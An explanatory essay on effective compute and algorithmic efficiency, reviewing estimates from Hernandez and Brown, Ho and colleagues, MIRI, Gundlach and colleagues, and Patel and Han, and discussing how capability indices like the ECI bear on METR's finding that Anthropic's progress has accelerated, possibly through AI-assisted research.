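# Effective compute trends and whether faster AI progress comes from AI doing AI research

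## What effective compute is, and why its slope matters

Effective compute measures the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted for the efficiency of the developer's methods, so that better methods count as extra computing power. Researchers plot effective compute, or an index of test scores that stands in for it, against time to see how fast AI is advancing. Some of these curves have steepened, which raises the question of whether AI systems have begun to speed up their own development.

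The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, review internal data and interview staff, and METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on benchmarks (standard tests) had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before its release.

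The figure of 1.9 describes the shape of a curve, and showing that AI caused that shape to change requires a different kind of evidence.

### Efficiency times computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, estimates that the largest training run up to 2023 took on the order of 10^25 FLOP. This count covers the run that produces the finished model and excludes experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas beforehand.

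Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. If a developer needed nine units of compute to reach some capability last year and needs three units this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The name is slightly misleading because it leaves out data. An essay in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter argues that much of the measured gain comes from better training data rather than new algorithms.

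Effective compute is the product of the two:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Efficiency is relative to a fixed reference year, in which it equals 1. If the reference year is 2023, the effective compute of a 2026 model is the number of operations its developer would have needed to reach the same capability with 2023 methods. Treating the formula's two factors as independent is a simplification, because some methods may save a larger share of the compute in a big training run than in a small one.

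Suppose that training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x a year. These rates are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Years elapsed | Training compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Orders of magnitude gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 225 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 125 | 27 | 3,375 | 3.53 |

On an ordinary axis, the effective-compute column looks flat in the early years and very steep in the latest, because it rises by 14 units in the first year and 3,150 in the third, even though the growth rate never changed. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Steady growth makes a straight line on this axis, and the line gets steeper only if growth speeds up. Its slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude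 (factors of ten) per year. Multiplying the two factors becomes adding their slopes: 0.70 for the 5x and 0.48 for the 3x make 1.18, which is 15x a year, or a doubling about every three months.

The 3x figure is uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate of about 3x a year for 2012 to 2023 but arrives at roughly 16x to 60x for 2023 to 2025. The *Gradient Updates* essay gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Combined with compute growth of 5x, that interval implies effective compute growth of 10x to 250x a year. Because the absolute slope is so uncertain, it is easier to ask whether the slope has changed, using the same measure before and after.

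### AlexNet and the first estimate

The idea took its present form at OpenAI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had fallen. They used the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later networks from scratch, mostly using public code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They calculated the compute used to train each network by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes.

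By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. Over the same period, the original rate of Moore's law would have made computing hardware about 11 times more efficient.

The 44x gain depends on small choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a gain of 30x. The gain also depends on the task. In machine translation, they found a 61x gain in only three years.

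The paper estimates that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying an earlier estimate of 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs by the 25x efficiency gain up to 2018. It describes this as its more speculative part and says 25x is probably too low, because its method measures savings only on things that some system can already do. The first system with a new ability may represent a far larger saving. For example, enlarging an earlier game-playing network until it reached the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, and the 25x figure doesn't include that saving.

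A factor of 7.5 million in six years is about 14x a year, close to the 15x in the worked example, but the mix of compute and efficiency growth is quite different. Training compute was growing about 8x a year and measured efficiency only about 1.7x.

OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the study for a general audience, compares adjusting compute from different years to adjusting dollars for inflation. The direction is reversed, because a dollar buys less each year while a unit of compute achieves more.

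A few years later, AI companies used the measure in their first safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, and also every three months. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the clause and criticises the looser schedule that replaced it in October 2024. OpenAI (2023) adopted a Preparedness Framework that December, which promised evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase" during training runs, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. A schedule based on raw training compute would have missed a model that became more capable through better methods alone. At the assumed 15x a year, effective compute at the frontier (the best that any model has reached by a given date) would grow 4x about every six months and 2x about every three.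 Neither clause is still in force. OpenAI has since revised its framework, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

### Effective compute is not the ECI

Nobody observes effective compute directly. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. Efficiency is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how much more compute old methods would have needed to reach a present-day capability, and those training runs never happened. Hernandez and Brown first considered defining effective compute by what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of computing power. They dropped that definition because no one could observe the answer, and instead imagined the 2012 models "scaled up", with more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

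Test results, by contrast, are observable, so most current arguments about acceleration rely on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI estimates statistically from many benchmarks, without counting operations. METR's figure of 1.9 refers to the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index.

An index of this kind can stand in for effective compute if each additional point corresponds to roughly the same multiple of effective compute across the scale. Linear growth in the index would then correspond to exponential growth in effective compute. But this relationship could change if developers began to train their models more narrowly for benchmark-style questions, because scores would climb faster without any matching rise in what the models can do elsewhere. An AECI slope 1.9 times as steep means 1.9 times as many index points per year, not that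 training got 1.9 times cheaper or that Anthropic's researchers became 1.9 times as productive.

### Jumps, bends and their causes

A progress curve can depart from its old line through a jump or a bend. A jump is a one-time rise in level, after which the curve climbs at its old rate. A bend is a lasting change in slope.

A jump and a bend in the curve look alike at first. In the worked example, suppose a new method makes training 15 times more efficient all at once and then yields nothing further. The curve rises by 2.35 orders of magnitude that year, 1.18 from the method and 1.18 from the usual trend. A bend that doubled the slope would produce the same rise. After two years, the total would be 3.5 orders of magnitude for the jump and 4.7 for the bend. Someone who looks after one year, with scores from only a few models, may be unable to tell which has happened.

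In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz grants that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once at Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated ratio of the new slope to the old from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The case for a steeper slope therefore relies on models that people outside the company cannot test.

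Even when a bend in effective compute is well established, we can't tell from the curve alone what caused it. Suppose growth rises from 15x a year to 225x, which doubles the slope on a log scale. Training compute could be growing 75x a year while algorithmic efficiency still grows 3x, or efficiency could be growing 45x while training compute still grows 5x. The curve is the same in both cases. In the second, however, the slope for efficiency has risen about three and a half times, from 0.48 to 1.65 orders of magnitude a year, so a moderate bend in the total can hide a much sharper one in algorithmic efficiency.

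METR's researchers said they were confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. That rules out explanations like the 75x one but leaves several others. A company may have hired more researchers, given them more experiment compute, or found a productive new training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gave that last kind of explanation for an earlier change. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The index could also be flawed.

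The remaining candidate is research automation, in which AI systems do part or all of the work of AI research, with or without human direction. The term is broader than recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor with no human involvement. METR did not report that Anthropic had reached that stage. Human researchers there remain in control, and most of the speed-up METR attributed to AI came from people using models as assistants. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted much of the assessment in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

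The cause of the speed-up matters because it affects whether progress will keep accelerating. If AI is the cause, better models could do more of the research and so produce still better models sooner. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen in months. A speed-up from a single new training method might not continue once developers have exhausted the method's gains.

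## Measuring algorithmic efficiency from training runs

If AI is speeding up AI research, the change should appear in algorithmic efficiency. The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of capability and estimate how much less training compute is needed to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers by training later networks from scratch. Large language models cost far more to train, so most researchers since then have estimated efficiency gains from published results.

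### Fitting a trend to published models

The figure of about 3x a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, that had been tested on WikiText or Penn Treebank, two long-established collections of text. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss measures how badly it predicts. They found the loss, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and amount of training text for 231 of the models. They then kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 of these.

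They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of a model and its dataset:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and A, B, α and β are constants. To bring in algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like a larger model and a larger dataset, growing exponentially with time. If t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates, the equation becomes:

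L = E + A/(N·e^(g_N·t))^α + B/(D·e^(g_D·t))^β

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so algorithmic progress alone makes effective compute grow at the rate g_N + g_D. The compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the equation attributes the lower loss to algorithmic progress over the four years between them.

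Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this equation. They judged each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version dropped E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data, and reached an R² of about 0.91 on the models left out. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew 2.7x per year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

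If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues were wary of this extrapolation because nothing in their dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

Fitting an equation avoids having to pick one threshold, such as AlexNet's accuracy. It in effect averages over many thresholds, as Anson Ho (2024) explains in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. But it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

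The equation also gives every developer the same efficiency on the same date, which is false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this could distort the result. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. A company with unusually good methods might lead the field while training on less data, which would make the equation underestimate the value of data and overestimate progress over time. If the companies with the best methods also had the largest datasets, it would overestimate the value of data and underestimate progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates, setting true progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

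There is some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, while the fit to historical models put it at about 0.04. The rate of progress has β in its denominator, so Whitfill calculates, as a rough first pass, that the fit overstates the rate by a factor of about nine. If that applied to the whole 3x a year, the true figure would be about 1.13x. Whitfill warns that the studies could differ for many other reasons, but Ho, reviewing the literature for Epoch AI, granted that the objection could be devastating. The same review gives the 2024 estimate an interval of 1.5x to 64x after an update to the data.

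### Estimates for newer models

The 2024 study stops at 2023 and covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the approach to later systems by replacing loss with a capability score estimated from 38 benchmarks. They related the score C to training compute F like this:

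C = k·ln(F) + b

The constant k is the number of points a model gains when compute grows by a fixed ratio, and b represents the quality of its algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. Three families had enough data, the first, second and 3.1 generations of Llama, with four models in each, and their average k was 0.168. Using this value to calculate b for every other model showed that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, excluding those trained on the outputs of larger ones. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

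Small errors in k change the estimated gain a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4x, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their overall range is 1x to 50x. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date, instead of those with the highest scores, they got 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

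MIRI's figure of 16x to 60x comes from a simpler method. For each of several score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Aaron Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. He then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median decline across thresholds was 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16x. The mean, weighted by his judgement of each threshold, was 1.76, or 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Overall, he expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

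The slopes for individual thresholds ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year. Each line has so few models that one pair of releases can produce an absurd rate. In an example from Epoch AI's review, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, over a year.

A commenter on Scher's post claimed that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models that had used a great deal of compute for their ability, were driving the result. Scher removed both and got a weighted mean of 44x, with the median still at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Scher also corrected his criticism that many Epoch Capabilities Index scores came from only two benchmarks, since the minimum is four. Other objections remain, including that newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at benchmarks,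 which Scher accepted as an important limitation. Many newer models are also reasoning models, which get higher scores by using computing power that the training figures don't include. The median was more robust than the 60x estimate, but neither is precise.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher measured catch-up efficiency, which is how much less compute developers need to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier efficiency is how much the best models improve with the same compute because of better methods.

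Catch-up can be faster because imitation is easier than discovery. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, according to figures Epoch AI quotes. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If the best existing model used 10^25 FLOP, distillation may let someone build a similar one for far less, but it doesn't show anyone how to build a better one with 10^25 FLOP. Rivals also benefit from just knowing that something is possible.

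Only frontier efficiency bears directly on whether AI is speeding up research. The hypothesis is that AI systems help a leading developer find better methods, so its best models improve faster at a given level of compute. Catch-up could speed up without any such help if other developers gained access to stronger teacher models. It could also fail to reflect a real acceleration at a company that kept its discoveries private. Catch-up is more relevant than frontier efficiency to the spread of dangerous capabilities to smaller developers.

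Catch-up is much easier to measure than frontier efficiency because it requires only dates, scores and compute estimates for existing models. Measuring frontier efficiency requires results from training runs that nobody has done. Both studies led by Ho estimate those results by assuming that a method's advantage is the same at every scale.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models. They began with ablations, which measure the effect of changing one component of a system. They took a modern transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced components such as its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and its way of encoding word order. Most of the modern components each reduced the compute needed by less than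 a factor of two.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted 21.7x efficiency advantage for the modern transformer over an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9x. After adding estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested, including better data, Gundlach and colleagues still had a total of less than 100x, compared with 22,000x in the 2024 study.

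Training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes revealed most of the missing gain. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy loss threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

A gap of this kind follows if loss falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. Suppose the loss above its minimum is a·C^(−p) for the old method and b·C^(−q) for the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. Let f(C) be the saving, so that the new method needs only C/f(C) to match the old method at C. Setting the two losses equal and solving gives:

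f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q were equal, the power of C would be zero and the saving would be constant, as the earlier studies assumed. When q is larger, the saving grows whenever developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything new. For example, if 1 − p/q is 0.35 and compute grows 4.1x a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, then the saving from a single invention grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or 1.64, each year.

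Only two of the changes examined clearly produced larger gains at larger scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data. A 2020 scaling law had set the amount of data too low, and the "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The old recipe becomes less efficient relative to the new one as scale increases. By contrast, a transformer without the main refinements made since 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one.

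Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the 2023 level for notable models, they get gains of 352x from the transformer, 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6x from the other changes they counted. The total is about 3,360x, which is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the decade's progress may have been only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give for hardware.

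These results make it hard to describe efficiency with one multiplier, because the multiplier depends on the scale and on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Efficiency rises about 63% a year when these models are compared with an LSTM, but the same models have a 2x advantage over an ordinary transformer at every size, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

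The two factors in the formula for effective compute, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, are also no longer independent. In the example above, suppose a developer doubles the slope of its training compute on a log scale, from 4.1x a year to about 17x. Growth in measured efficiency would also rise, from 1.64x a year to 2.7x, even though researchers had found nothing new. An analyst who treated the factors as independent could wrongly attribute that rise to faster research.

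The experiments were small. The largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out in its review that the conclusions require extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. LSTMs might also look better if they had received the years of tuning that transformers have. The finding that scale matters a lot is safer to rely on than the exact figure of 352x.

### How much of it is data

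The 2024 study could not determine whether a model needed less text because its algorithm learned more efficiently or because the text was better. Beren Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data makes up most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, which they define as whatever is left after accounting for compute. Epoch AI's review, which reaches much the same conclusion, compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3. The two models appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10x a year, they would differ a million-fold, which is hard to attribute to changes in architecture alone. The review also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

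*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) is the most direct test. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss isn't comparable between different datasets. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12.0x as much compute, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7x as much. Together, the improvements amounted to 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, which is well below the 44x obtained by multiplying the two gains.

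Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is about half the usual 3x. Their runs were too small to benefit from some innovations, and every run used the same tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens). The data result may not carry over to large models. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Many model improvements were also valuable because they kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that a comparison of small runs can't detect.

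Improvements in data make efficiency gains harder to explain as well as harder to measure. Epoch AI's review reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs. If a company buys better training data from human experts, its models become more efficient to train whether or not AI has made its researchers more productive. But data work could also be well suited to automation. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could try many datasets and keep the ones that produce better models.

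### Could these series reveal a bend?

The estimates differ in what they measure, and most of them are very uncertain.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Frontier models, using benchmark scores | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x, for the overall expectation of 20x |
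| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1x | No comparable interval |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025, small runs | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |

In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress had changed by letting it differ before and after the start of a chosen year, for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but usually only slightly, and the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but described the test as statistically under-powered, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The test also used several years of data on each side of the cutoff, whereas a test for a speed-up in late 2025 would have only about a year of data after it.

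A doubled slope would turn an efficiency gain of 6x a year into 36x, which is still inside the range of 1x to 50x. But this comparison overstates the difficulty of detecting a bend a little, because an error that stays the same before and after the bend partly cancels out of the slope ratio. Suppose frontier scores rise 0.55 points a year, about the rate the 2025 study found, while compute grows 4.5x. With k at 0.168, compute accounts for 0.25 points of the rise and efficiency for 0.30. If scores then rose twice as fast with no change in compute growth, efficiency would have to account for 0.85 points, 2.8 times as much as before. With the other values of k from the Llama families, the ratio is between 2.5 and 3.2. This range is much narrower than the 4x to 20x range in the yearly rates, so a large bend might be detectable even though the yearly rate itself is so uncertain.

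The calculation depends on how fast training compute grew before and after the change, which outsiders can often only estimate. If compute growth had risen from 4.5x to 20x a year at the same time, the efficiency ratio would be 2.0 instead of 2.8. Missing public compute figures also keep some models out of the data. For instance, Scher's series omits OpenAI's o1 because there was no good estimate of its compute, although it would have been the first model in one of his upper score ranges.

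Reinforcement learning can also distort measurements of efficiency. In this stage, which follows pre-training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Patel and Han say that much of the progress of the past two years has come from it. Compute databases generally record only pre-training, and in its review Epoch AI found too little public data to estimate a trend for later stages. A developer that moved spending from pre-training to reinforcement learning would therefore seem to get higher scores from less compute. Measured efficiency would start rising faster at about that time, partly because the records omitted a growing share of the compute.

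Controlled experiments avoid most of these gaps, which is why the last range in the table is so narrow. But Patel and Han compared public recipes, one for each year, at about a millionth of the compute of a 10^25 FLOP training run. A recent speed-up inside one company would not appear in their data. The company could look for one by rerunning its older recipes at several scales and comparing them with its current methods, using compute records that outsiders don't have.

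## Building one capability index from many benchmarks

Outsiders can collect models' benchmark scores even though they can't rerun a company's old training recipes. An index built from those scores, such as the ECI, lets researchers track progress over several years without compute figures.

One benchmark isn't enough, because each covers only a narrow range of ability. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both come close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The scores don't show how far apart the two models are in either case. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, addresses this problem with a method that puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method for the ECI.

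### A curve for each benchmark

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This S-shaped curve turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the curve is steep.

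Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 150 and an illustrative slope of 0.1. For a model with a capability of 140, α × (C − D) is −1 and the expected score is 27%. For a model with a capability of 155, α × (C − D) is 0.5 and the expected score is 62%. The table adds a benchmark B with the same slope and a difficulty of 180.

| Model's capability | Expected score on A | Expected score on B |
|---|---|---|
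| 140 | 27% | 2% |
| 155 | 62% | 8% |
| 160 | 73% | 12% |
| 170 | 88% | 27% |
| 180 | 95% | 50% |
| 190 | 98% | 73% |

The formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists and educational testers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Exam designers normally work with right and wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a whole benchmark because question-level results are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves and entering them separately would make it count about twice as much.

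Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but the method works with missing scores as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests. A standard least-squares program minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on large values. The estimated capabilities rose roughly linearly over time, and the method did not assume this trend, because it did not use release dates or training compute.

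Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. The 2025 paper sets both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-5 at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Differences between scores can be meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

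### Extending the scale

When models start to saturate a benchmark, meaning that they score close to the maximum, its scores no longer distinguish between them. The index can then use a harder benchmark to compare them if some models have been tested on both.

Suppose the difficulty and slope of benchmark A are known and those of benchmark B are not. One model scores 73% on A and 12% on B, and a stronger one scores 88% on A and 27% on B. Their scores on A correspond to capabilities of 160 and 170. Their scores on B correspond to α × (C − D) values of about −2 and −1. Ten points of capability therefore raise this value by about 1, so B's slope is about 0.1. The stronger model would need another ten points to score 50% on B, so B's difficulty is about 180. If a new model scores 98% on A and 73% on B, its score on B places its capability at about 190, beyond the range that A measures well.

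Benchmark A alone would give a poor estimate for that model. A score of 97% would put it at 185 on the index and a score of 99% at 196, so an error of one percentage point either way covers a range of 11 points. The same error on benchmark B, from 72% to 74%, covers only about one point.

For example, Epoch AI found that many of the cybersecurity benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were close to saturated, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits (ways of turning a software flaw into an attack). The gap became clear when researchers released harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

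The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate while almost every model scores near zero, because the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Better estimates require results from stronger models. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so a model's ECI can shift even if its own results haven't changed. The most recent scores are the least settled, but they are the ones needed to tell whether the rate of progress has recently changed.

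### From index points to effective compute

Ho and colleagues used training compute only after the index was complete, when they estimated efficiency gains. Their equation was C = k·ln(F) + b, where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

This equation also connects capability to effective compute. If b₀ is the value of b in the reference year, a model with a higher b needs less compute for the same score, and the saving is a factor of e^((b − b₀)/k). That factor is its algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute, E, is then F × e^((b − b₀)/k), and substituting it into the equation gives:

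C = k·ln(E) + b₀

Each additional unit of capability multiplies effective compute by e^(1/k), whether the gain came from more compute or from better methods.

The 2025 paper's scores can be roughly converted to ECI points. The paper gives GPT-5 a score of 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores of 1.81 and 1.97. The ECI gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 20 points, so one ECI point is about 0.034 to 0.042 of the paper's units. With the paper's average k of 0.168, one point corresponds to about a 1.2x to 1.3x increase in effective compute, and ten points to about 8x to 12x. Using the separate values of k for the three Llama families widens the ten-point range to between 5x and 33x.

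An index point equals a fixed multiple of effective compute only if k is the same for all methods and at every level of capability. Ho and colleagues assumed this because they had too little data to test it, and they noted that new algorithms might change k instead of b. Across all their models, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but newer models had both more compute and better methods, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of compute when methods stay fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, which is a reason to doubt that k is constant.

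If the multiple of effective compute needed to gain one index point changes, the index's slope can change even while effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. Suppose effective compute grows 15x a year and each point takes 1.25x as much as the last. The index then rises about 12 points a year. If each point above some level took only 1.12x, the same growth would add about 24 points a year, and someone looking at the index might conclude that research had sped up.

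### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

Changing the units of an index can't cause this kind of error. If progress goes from 10 ECI points a year to 20, then on a scale with units 25 times as large it goes from 0.4 to 0.8, and the slope doubles either way. Shifting the zero point doesn't affect slopes. This is why Epoch AI can call absolute slopes meaningless and still treat relative changes in slope as evidence of faster or slower progress.

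A non-linear change of scale, by contrast, can change the shape of a trend. Suppose the best scores at the end of five successive years are 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, which form a straight line. If every point above 120 counts double, the scores become 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160. The ranking of the models is the same, but the slope doubles after the third year. The reverse change would remove a real bend. To know which scale is right, researchers need some reason to believe that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the bottom.

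Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, at least in theory, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the spacing between scores comes from the choice of the logistic curve, much as the spacing of IQ scores comes from fitting them to a bell curve.

A check on the results in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues illustrates the problem. They replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about equally well. Across ten rounds of testing on held-out data, the R² was 0.868 for the straight line and 0.864 for the logistic curve. Yet the two versions imply different distances between models. On the logistic curve, going from 73% to 88% takes about the same gain in capability as going from 95% to 98%. On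 the straight line, it takes five times the gain. How well they fit doesn't show which is right, and they disagree most near the top of a benchmark, where the strongest models tend to be.

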